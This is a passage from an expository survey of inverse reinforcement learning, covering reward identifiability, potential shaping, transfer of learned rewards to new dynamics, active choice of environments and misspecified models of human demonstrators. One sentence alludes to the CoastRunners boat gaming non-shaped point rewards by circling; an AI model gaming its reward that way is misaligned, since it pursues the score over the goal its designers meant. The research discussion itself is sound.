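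Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved a lower bound. With deterministic dynamics and a demonstrator who fits the model, no method can make the squared error in the weights fall faster than 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Their upper bound requires a minimum number of demonstrations and features whose weights all affect behaviour. If no reward in the permitted class explains the demonstrator, the method approaches the best reward in that class, and more data doesn't remove the remaining mismatch. The paper contains no experiments.

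Another of their results explains what happens without a small set of features. Take any policy p that gives every action some probability, and define the cost of an action as c(s, a) = −log p(a|s). In the soft Bellman equations, the value of a state at the last step is

V(s) = −log Σₐ exp(−c(s, a)) = −log Σₐ p(a|s) = −log 1 = 0.

Since the future adds nothing, the same calculation gives zero at every earlier step, and the best policy for this cost is p itself. Any set of policies can therefore be rewritten as a set of costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that inferring a cost from such a set is equivalent to behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. The calculation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so knowing them doesn't help. In a state that nobody demonstrated, this cost is just the cloned policy's prediction of the action in another form.

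The saving in demonstrations thus comes from restricting the cost, as the 64 region features do in the grid. A separate feature for each of the 65,536 combinations of state and action could represent any reward, but Abbeel and Ng's formula would then require about 190 million trajectories instead of 100,000. A neural network falls in between, depending on which costs its design and training favour. Guided cost learning therefore needed extra penalties on the shape of the cost.

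Restricting the policy can reduce the number of demonstrations needed just as much. Foster and colleagues obtain a rate of d/n for cloning when the logarithm of the policy's probabilities is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, inferring a cost is preferable when the cost is simple and the policy is hard to describe, and cloning is preferable when the policy is simple and the cost is hard to describe. The control law u = −1.5x from the earlier example illustrates the second case. It has a single parameter, but no cost with a non-negative weight on drift and a positive weight on effort makes it optimal.

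Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, found a similar pattern with another alternative to cloning. Their programs learn to infer which action led from one state to the next, and combine this with videos of an expert that aren't labelled with actions. This often takes fewer labelled examples than cloning. Their explanation is that the link between two successive states and an action tends to be simpler and less random than the expert's policy.

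### Learning from a single trajectory

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, tested how well a restricted cost can be learned from one demonstration. Their method uses the maximum-entropy model. It solves the forward problem for the current weights and treats the resulting trajectory as a bad example, which avoids sampling many alternatives to the demonstration. It then changes the weights to make the demonstration more probable than the bad example, and accepts the change only if the next solution is closer to the demonstration in features or cost.

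In the main test, a simulated arm with seven joints had to reach a target past four boxes, and the cost had 37 features. At first the method had learned so little about the boxes that its solution went straight through them. That trajectory was a useful bad example, and random variations on the demonstration would probably never have included it. The method needed 14 sampled trajectories in all. An older method needed 55 and produced a slightly worse movement, and another used 20 and left the arm almost motionless. The true cost of the new method's movement was 14 per cent higher than that of the best possible movement.

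A single trajectory can provide many equations for learning the cost. The movement lasted one second, with 100 time steps and seven joint torques at each. By the earlier stationarity argument, that gives up to 700 equations for 37 weights, although some may be redundant. The conditions were also ideal, because Mehrdad and colleagues generated the demonstration by optimising a cost with the same features and solver that the learner used. There was therefore no human error and no missing feature.

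They then moved the boxes and the target so that the arm had to pass between the obstacles. The learned movement had twice the true cost of the best one, but it avoided the obstacles, while the best one hit them. Mehrdad and colleagues had tuned the true weights for the original layout, so a lower true cost no longer meant a better movement.

Human demonstrations are harder to fit than those generated by a solver. *Minimal Observations Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Predicting Human Box-Lifting Motions* (2025) applies the method to people lifting heavy boxes, with ten candidate costs drawn from biomechanics. The predicted joint angles were off by 11.5 degrees on average, a smaller error than comparable methods produced. The researchers had to search systematically for suitable algorithm settings, and they let the weights change during the lift. The fitted weights favoured low torques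 in the legs at first, then smooth movement, and finally avoiding the table. That is a plausible account of how people lift, but weights that vary over time also give the model more freedom to fit any motion. One demonstration was enough for the simulated arm because there were only a few weights to fit.

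## Whether a learned cost carries over to new conditions

A machine can use an inferred cost to predict the demonstrator under the same dynamics, or to plan after the dynamics have changed. Rawat and Rust stress that costs that give the same predictions in the first case can lead to different plans in the second. Economists know this difficulty as Lucas's critique. People's decision rules change when regulation changes, so a model of their old decision rules predicts their new behavior poorly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the critique as a motivation.

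### A button that leads somewhere else

Suppose a machine has two positions, away from the goal and at the goal, and two buttons. The right button takes it to the goal or keeps it there, and the left button takes it away or keeps it away. Being at the goal is worth a per step, pressing the right button is worth b in itself, and the discount factor is 0.9. Pressing right then brings b now and 0.9a at the next step. The later options are the same whichever button the demonstrator presses, so the advantage of right over left is

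b + 0.9a.

The demonstrator's behaviour depends on a and b only through this sum. The right button has an advantage of 0.9 for someone who cares only about the goal (a = 1, b = 0), and also for someone who simply likes pressing it (a = 0, b = 0.9). Under the maximum-entropy model both press right 71 per cent of the time, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited data.

If the controls are reversed, so that the left button leads to the goal, the advantage of pressing right becomes b − 0.9a. This is −0.9 for the person who wants the goal, who switches to the left button, but still 0.9 for the other person. A machine that had learned "pressing right is good" would keep pressing right and stay away from the goal, even though its reward had fitted the demonstrations perfectly.

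The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the last term cancels the reward for being at the goal, and the middle term adds 0.9 whenever the machine moves to the goal or stays there. Under the original controls, this happens exactly when someone presses right, so the new reward is 0.9 for pressing right and 0 for pressing left.

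Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because nearly all of the added terms cancel. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀).

For a bounded potential and γ below 1, the term left at the end of the trajectory shrinks to zero. In a task with a fixed end, the potential has to be zero there. Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The points in CoastRunners were also meant to guide the player, but they did not have this form. A boat can't gain reward from a potential by going round in circles, because it loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in.

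Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the decision problem. When the dynamics are known and fixed, other changes can also preserve the optimal policy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

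The shaping terms cancel under any dynamics as long as s′ is the state that the machine actually reaches. But if a learning program stores the shaped reward as a function of state and action, it attaches the 0.9 to pressing the button instead of to reaching the goal. If the button later leads elsewhere, the stored reward still reflects where it used to lead, and the terms no longer cancel.

### What unlimited demonstrations can determine

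Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out exactly how much remains unknown under the maximum-causal-entropy model. Suppose the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the weight λ on entropy are known, and so is the demonstrator's policy π, which gives every action some probability. Then for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

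To check this, add γE[v(s′)] to both sides. The left side becomes the value of taking action a and continuing optimally, and the right side becomes λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The soft maximum of the right side over the actions is v(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. The Bellman equation therefore holds for any v. (Belomestny and colleagues' formula for compatible costs is the same result with the sign reversed.)

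A simple count agrees with the theorem. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). In the two-button example, setting v equal in both positions gives a reward for pressing right, up to a constant, while setting it higher by 1 at the goal gives the reward for being there. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that many methods tacitly assume equal values everywhere, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator never looks ahead.

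In their 2026 paper on learning rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Demonstrations under one set of dynamics determine the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes where the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the scale of the reward is also unknown.

Seeing the same person plan over a different period can supply the missing information. If the demonstrator knows that the task ends after a certain number of presses, someone who wants to be at the goal has no reason to prefer either button on the last press, because the move can't bring any later reward. Someone who likes the right button still presses it 71 per cent of the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give conditions under which behaviour with such a deadline determines the reward up to a constant. The reward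 must not change over time, any reward at the end must be known, and the actions must have sufficiently varied effects. Changing the discount factor can also help. With γ = 0.5, the person who wants the goal presses right only 62 per cent of the time, while the other person's behaviour doesn't change.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to rule out rewards for pressing buttons is to make the reward depend only on the current state from the start, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) does. The shaped reward then meets this restriction only if γΦ(s′) is the same whichever action the machine takes. In the example, one button leads to the goal and the other away from it, so the potential must be equal in both positions, and shaping can only add a constant.

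The argument extends to larger systems if all their states are linked. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked and the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy equals the true reward up to a constant, so it works under any dynamics. They also prove that only a state-only reward can work under all dynamics.

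Linking can fail in ordinary settings. Suppose a robot on a chessboard-like grid must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between black and white squares. Adding c to the reward of each black square and subtracting c/γ from that of each white square leaves every policy's ranking unchanged. If the robot later gains the ability to stand still, the altered reward will give it a spurious reason to stop on a black square.

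Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also found a gap in the theorem. If the demonstrator has only one possible action, chance transitions may link all the states, but the behaviour gives no information about the cost. The theorem's condition is sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state offers at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states. They also show that some policies cannot be explained by a cost that depends only on the state. For instance, a person who avoids tiring movements may care about the actions themselves.

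Fu and colleagues' algorithm, *adversarial IRL*, trains a discriminator against a policy, as Ho and Ermon's imitation method does. But its discriminator, which here estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, has a prescribed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the learner's current policy, g is the reward to keep, and h is a second network that accounts for any shaping. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). At the end of training, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in Ho and Ermon's method. But because the formula for D contains π, D = 1/2 implies f = log π(a|s), so the discriminator still contains information about the demonstrator.

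Without the split into g and h, f would reward imitating the demonstrator's actions. For the two buttons, this reward is log 0.71 for right and log 0.29 for left, which again differ by 0.9. With the split, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, both up to constants, if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state.

Fu and colleagues first tried small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and performed optimally under new dynamics, while a version that let g depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random. They then ran two larger simulations. In one, a point had to reach a target in a maze after the opening in a wall moved from the left side to the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had to run forwards with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. The table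 gives their average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

| Source of the behaviour in the new conditions | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward for state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Adversarial version of guided cost learning, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Policy copied by Ho and Ermon's method | −29.9 | −58.8 |
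| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With a state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown, but it scored only 41 per cent of what it did with the true reward. A state-only reward was not enough by itself. The version of guided cost learning, which scores whole trajectories, also failed with one, though it had learned poorly even in the original conditions. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, restricting the reward to states lowered adversarial IRL's score from 1,840 to 892 even though conditions did not change.

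These tests suited the theory fairly well. Programs trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, and Fu and colleagues chose environments whose states were linked. The learner could practise as much as it needed in the new conditions, so the tests show that the learned reward was still useful after the change, but not that the robot could adapt immediately.

Later results have been mixed. In Wizwand's benchmark listing *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* (2026), adversarial IRL has a normalised score of 6 after a change to a similar maze, compared with 96 for a newer method. The listing omits which form of reward adversarial IRL used, so the score doesn't refute Fu and colleagues' result.

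Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a discriminator only indicates how to correct the current policy, which makes training unstable and the resulting reward unreliable. Their algorithm takes a large step in the reward and improves the policy only within a small distance of the previous one. It then shortens the reward step just enough to make the new policy exactly optimal for the corrected reward, which avoids fully solving the forward problem in each round. In a small grid world, the method recovered the true reward except for the usual ambiguity about when rewards arrive, so better optimisation doesn't remove the need for assumptions about the reward.

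*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested transfer to new goals rather than new dynamics. It inferred rewards from Arctic shipping routes, froze them and trained new agents to reach goals held out from the data. Agents trained with the state-only reward of adversarial IRL reached the goal in 81 per cent of episodes, compared with 59 per cent for a nonlinear version and 9 per cent for random actions. Surprisingly, a frozen discriminator from Ho and Ermon's method did about as well as the nonlinear reward, at 62 per cent, though its results varied more between runs. The discriminator had presumably not converged, because a converged one would contain no information.

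### Demonstrations under two sets of dynamics

The two buttons suggest another remedy, which needs no assumption about whether actions matter. If the same person demonstrates with normal and with reversed controls, the recordings determine two advantages:

b + 0.9a = 0.9,

b − 0.9a = −0.9.

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0. Shaping changes the reward without changing the behavior it produces, and the dynamics determine which changes do this. A false reward therefore fits the demonstrations from both environments only if it differs from the true reward by a change that both allow. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if constants are the only such changes. For finitely many states, this is a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities, so one can check it before collecting any demonstrations.

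With limited data, the two environments must also differ enough. Suppose the second machine isn't reversed but slightly unreliable, so that each button has the opposite effect 5 per cent of the time. The second equation becomes b + 0.81a = 0.81, and the solution is still a = 1 and b = 0. But if sampling error makes the right-hand side 0.76, the solution becomes a = 1.56 and b = −0.5. With reversed controls, an error of the same size would change a from 1 to only 1.03.

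*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme case. The demonstrator prefers one of two states to the other, but its actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so it acts nearly at random in both. The opposite of the true reward explains this behaviour almost perfectly, even though the two environments satisfy the rank condition. In a third environment where actions do matter, a planner with the reversed reward performs badly.

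Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between environments by the angle between their two sets of possible shaping terms. All environments share the constants, so the smallest angle is always zero and the second smallest, θ, is the one that matters. If both demonstrators are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss under any other dynamics is at most proportional to

ε / sin²(θ/2).

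For small angles, halving θ quadruples the bound. The constant factor can be enormous because, with the usual entropy, it grows exponentially with the effective length of the task. The paper presents the bound as a worst case and leaves open whether it can be improved.

Experiments tested whether a reward learned from two demonstrators transfers to new conditions, using a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent one square too far. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learner then had to plan with either a south wind or permuted movement commands. The reward transferred better when the wind during the demonstrations was stronger, because the two demonstrators' environments then differed more. The experiments used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator, far more than anyone would collect from people.

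A cost learned in a single environment can transfer to some extent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the extra loss stays small if the new dynamics are close enough to the old ones, as measured by the largest of the angles. The cost is more likely to transfer to a slightly heavier robot than to one with reversed controls.

### Choosing the next environment

If varied dynamics help, someone has to choose which ones to use. A laboratory can easily change an object's friction or mass, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed list of environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known level of randomness.

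The choice of environment depends on how much the demonstrator's behaviour would change if the weights changed. With normal controls, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 0.9 has no effect on the two-button demonstrator, so further recordings narrow down only the sum b + 0.9a. Recordings with reversed controls would show how that sum splits into a and b. Villin and colleagues summarise this sensitivity in a matrix for each environment and add up the matrices of the environments used so far. An environment has a large *information gain* if it would help narrow down combinations of weights on which the learner has little evidence.

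Their algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations in every environment in turn, because it can't yet estimate the information gains reliably.
2. In the active phase, it re-estimates the weights after each round and requests the next demonstrations in the environment with the largest estimated gain.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a listed environment is at most its remaining information gain times a factor for the statistical error. The learner keeps choosing the environment with the largest gain, so all the gains shrink. After the warm-up, the worst loss across the list is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. The earlier 1/n rate of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour was for a single, fixed environment. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate, whereas the corresponding guarantee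 for taking environments in turn gets worse as the list grows. In environments outside the list, there can be an additional error from weights that can't be learned from any listed environment, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

The experiments used simulated demonstrators in small problems. In one set, the learner saw 100 demonstrations across ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues then measured the learner's worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In the first column of results, the ten environments differed from one another about equally, while in the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest. The figures are losses multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

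| Method | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement in the first column came from using several environments. Choosing them carefully added little, though it mattered more when the list contained near-duplicates. The last two rows count against the claim that a reward is the most transferable definition of a task, because a reward inferred in one environment and re-optimised in each new one did worse than a cloned policy that never adapted.

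In a second experiment, the learner had 100 mazes with the same three goals but different walls. Active choice without the warm-up reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the 1/n theorem only covers the version with a warm-up, which caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

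For demonstrations, the learner often selected mazes where walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable squares is better than another. A person might find it odd to demonstrate an impossible task, and might not wander as the model predicts. The method also has to solve a forward problem for each environment, and Villin and colleagues have not yet tried it with neural-network rewards.

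### Averaging over the rewards that remain

Sometimes the demonstrations come from one environment and nobody can collect more, so a planner must act on a reward that the data do not determine. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, group existing approaches by how they handle this. Many methods arbitrarily pick one reward compatible with the demonstrations, which works if that reward is correct. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the compatible rewards, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. A third group minimises the average loss over the compatible rewards.

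A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the best average performance across the rewards compatible with the demonstrations is the one that is optimal for their average. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the *centroid* of the compatible rewards. The set of compatible rewards is unbounded, so they have to average over a bounded part of it, and the result depends on which part they choose.

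For the two buttons, the compatible rewards are those with b + 0.9a = 0.9. If a and b must lie between −1 and 1, a can range from about −0.11 to 1, and the centroid is a = 0.44 and b = 0.5. After the controls are reversed, the left button is worth 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.4 and the right button 0.5, so the planner presses right. If b must instead lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the centroid moves to a = 0.72 and b = 0.25, and the planner presses left. With the first set of bounds, the worst-case approach would press right 55 per cent of the time and left 45 per cent.

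The usual choice is to give equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some demonstrations more likely than others before any data is collected, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards. They replace the cube of rewards with a region in which every policy has an equal share, derive a formula for its centroid, and estimate that centroid from recordings alone. This removes one arbitrary preference, but the planner's choice of button after the reversal is still a guess at what the demonstrator would press. A single demonstration with the new controls would be better evidence than any average.

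## When the demonstrator is not what the model assumes

Averaging over the compatible rewards makes sense only if the true reward is one of them, and that depends on how the demonstrator chooses. Every method so far has assumed a rule that leads from goals to behaviour, such as perfect optimality or exponential noise. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) describe a learner that assumes a rule f while the demonstrator follows a rule g. With unlimited data, the learner knows the demonstrator's policy g(R) exactly, where R is the true reward, and looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). If f and g differ, R′ can differ from R, in which case more recordings only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

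### Giving in to temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop. When she reaches the shop, she goes in and eats. Another branch was closer to her starting point, so she should have gone there if she wanted a donut, or kept walking if she wanted the café. No fixed preference makes her path optimal, so a model with exponential noise has to treat part of it as random error.

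Psychologists have a better explanation, *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a café worth 10 and five steps away counts for 10/6 ≈ 1.7, and a donut worth 6 and three steps away counts for 6/4 = 1.5, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for 6 and the café, now two steps away, for 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she now prefers the donut. This reversal can't happen with the usual discount factor γ, because both values grow by the same proportion with every step.

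Alice is *naive* because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, who has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*, knows what would happen at the door and takes a longer route that avoids it. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that allows for both kinds of agent, as well as agents who don't discount at all, and infers preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise together. In one test, the agent ate donuts on two occasions and went to the café on a third. A model without time inconsistency implied that the agent preferred donuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café, a slight lean toward the option it had chosen less often.

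Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, then asked them to explain paths like Alice's and Beth's. The participants found giving in to temptation and avoiding it the most plausible explanations. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret one another. It can't show that the inferred preference is correct, because Alice is fictional and one could also take her preference at the door, rather than the one she set out with, as her true preference.

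### From behaviour to goal

A learner could try to infer the person's way of planning from the data too, instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't settle the matter, even if one prefers simple explanations. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's policy is the product of a reward R and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy.
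2. For every possible reward, some planner produces the observed policy. Even complete knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no reward.
3. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest that fit, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives leaves the policy unchanged. The new description is hardly any longer.
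5. The pair that people would accept as a reasonable account of someone's wants and mistakes is more complex than the absurd ones.

The person who carries the cup the long way round could be any of three kinds of agent. A rational agent does this to protect the laptop. An anti-rational agent, which always chooses what is worst by its own standards, does it if it wants the coffee above the laptop. An indifferent agent, whose reward is zero, might do it simply because that is how it behaves. Reversing the controls distinguished the person who wanted the goal from the person who liked the right button, but it doesn't help here, because an anti-rational agent with reward −R acts like a rational agent with reward R under any dynamics.

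The second and fourth steps are almost trivial to prove. For the third, Armstrong and Mindermann note that any program describing a pair already determines the policy. With a few more instructions, the program can describe a person who follows that policy whatever the reward, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. One could invent a programming language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest description, so they restrict the claim to languages that express these simple operations briefly.

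The fifth step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's irrationality would have to include the size of every such effect. Even if the conjecture is false, the fourth step still implies that simplicity cannot be used to choose between R and −R.

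Armstrong and Mindermann's own solution is to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Evans and colleagues' program has such assumptions too. Its list of possible agents includes impatient ones but no anti-rational ones, which rules out the conclusion that Alice hates everything she walks towards. The exponential-noise model also rules this out, by assuming that better actions are always more likely. Part of these methods' answer therefore comes from the designer, although the argument doesn't refute the methods.

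Another reply is to use evidence other than the demonstrations, for example by asking Alice whether she regrets the donut. This too needs an assumption, that people's reports mostly reflect their wishes, because speech is also behaviour and an anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what she meant. That assumption is much easier to accept than a numerical model of every bias, but it isn't entirely safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

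### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate proved that with the exponential-noise model, assuming the wrong amount of noise changes only the scale of the weights, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the example with three routes, the fit gave a weight of 1.54 on time near the laptop. If the person is less consistent than the model assumes, so that costs have only half the assumed influence on choices, the true weight is 3.08. Both weights rank every policy in the same order. Villin and colleagues reach the same conclusion, provided the rescaled weights stay within the permitted bounds.

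If the learner needs only the best policy, not the whole ranking, the model that bases noise on the value of acting optimally afterwards tolerates much more error. According to Skalse and Abate, the demonstrator only has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Alice doesn't meet this condition if she really wants the café, because her most likely action at the door of the donut shop is the wrong one. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

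A wrong discount factor, by contrast, can lead the learner to infer rewards that favor the wrong action. For the machine with two buttons, the advantage of the right button was b + γa, where a is the reward for being at the goal and b the reward for pressing right. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the advantage is 1, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89. The learner accepts any rewards with b + 0.89a = 1, including a = −200 and b = 179. Under the person's own discount factor, these rewards give the right button an advantage of 179 − 180 = −1, so the best policy is to press left.

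*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor is not guaranteed to give nearly correct policies, although Skalse and Abate had expected in their first paper that it would. The later paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. Someone who presses right 50.25 per cent of the time and someone who does so 49.75 per cent of the time have opposite preferences but are almost impossible to tell apart.

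These are worst cases over all possible rewards. The button example needs two huge rewards that nearly cancel. If neither a nor b could exceed 1 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the advantage by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

### A more hopeful result

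In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value. This demonstrator's probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the recordings. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

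Their positive result requires two conditions. A single reward must fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once a rising reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising that reward further must not make them switch back. Under these conditions,

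expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the model's in the states the person visits. A better model of the person then guarantees a smaller maximum error.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. When the discount factor is wrong, D is at most proportional to the error, but this bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound allows a divergence of about 3.6. By comparison, the divergence between pressing right 71 per cent of the time and pressing at random is only about 0.09.

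The errors were milder in simulations. In three grid worlds, the learner inferred the reward for reaching a goal from demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray or who were too short-sighted. In the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, it inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the closer the demonstrators were to the learner's model of them, the smaller the errors in the inferred reward.

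Ten people also played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' combined recordings and treated it as the true human policy. As they shifted the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell.

Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, that nobody knows how often the concavity condition holds, and that the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor measure of how differently the rewards rank policies. The experiments don't answer these objections, because each had only one unknown number, and such a small class can't contain large rewards that cancel each other out. The results are compatible, and the practical disagreement is about whether a designer can restrict the reward this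 tightly without excluding what the person wants.

### What the person knew and what the records show

A model can describe a person's planning correctly and still be wrong about what the person knew. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. The learner may also be wrong about which actions were possible, or treat a reflex, such as hitting back at an attacker, as a considered choice.

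Steinhardt and Evans simulate procrastination to show how the inference goes wrong over time. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, and finishing early is slightly better. An optimal agent would do it on the first day or never. After she had put it off for six days, a model that assumed optimality with random noise assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. She then did the task on the last possible day. The model explained the whole episode as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

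Short records cause a different problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small mistakes about how the work leads to it could easily score lower, so choosing between them by predictive accuracy would favour the wrong reward. Many records don't include day 100. Online services often have brief snapshots of many people, and when they follow one person for years, they may record the hours spent reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed.

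### Assuming less about the demonstrator

Some methods try to use a demonstrator's imperfection instead of treating it as noise, for example when the demonstrator is still learning the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward that explains how a learner's policy changes from one update to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only trajectories, but assumes that the agent's learning rate is small and known to the observer. When the demonstrator is a person, the observer has access to neither the policy updates nor the learning rate.

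In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume less about the demonstrator. Their example is a service that recommends films to someone who is still discovering which films they like. In one version of the problem, they assume only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice. If the person's total loss after T choices is at most √T, the observer's is at most 1 + √T, or about 1 per cent per choice after 10,000 choices.

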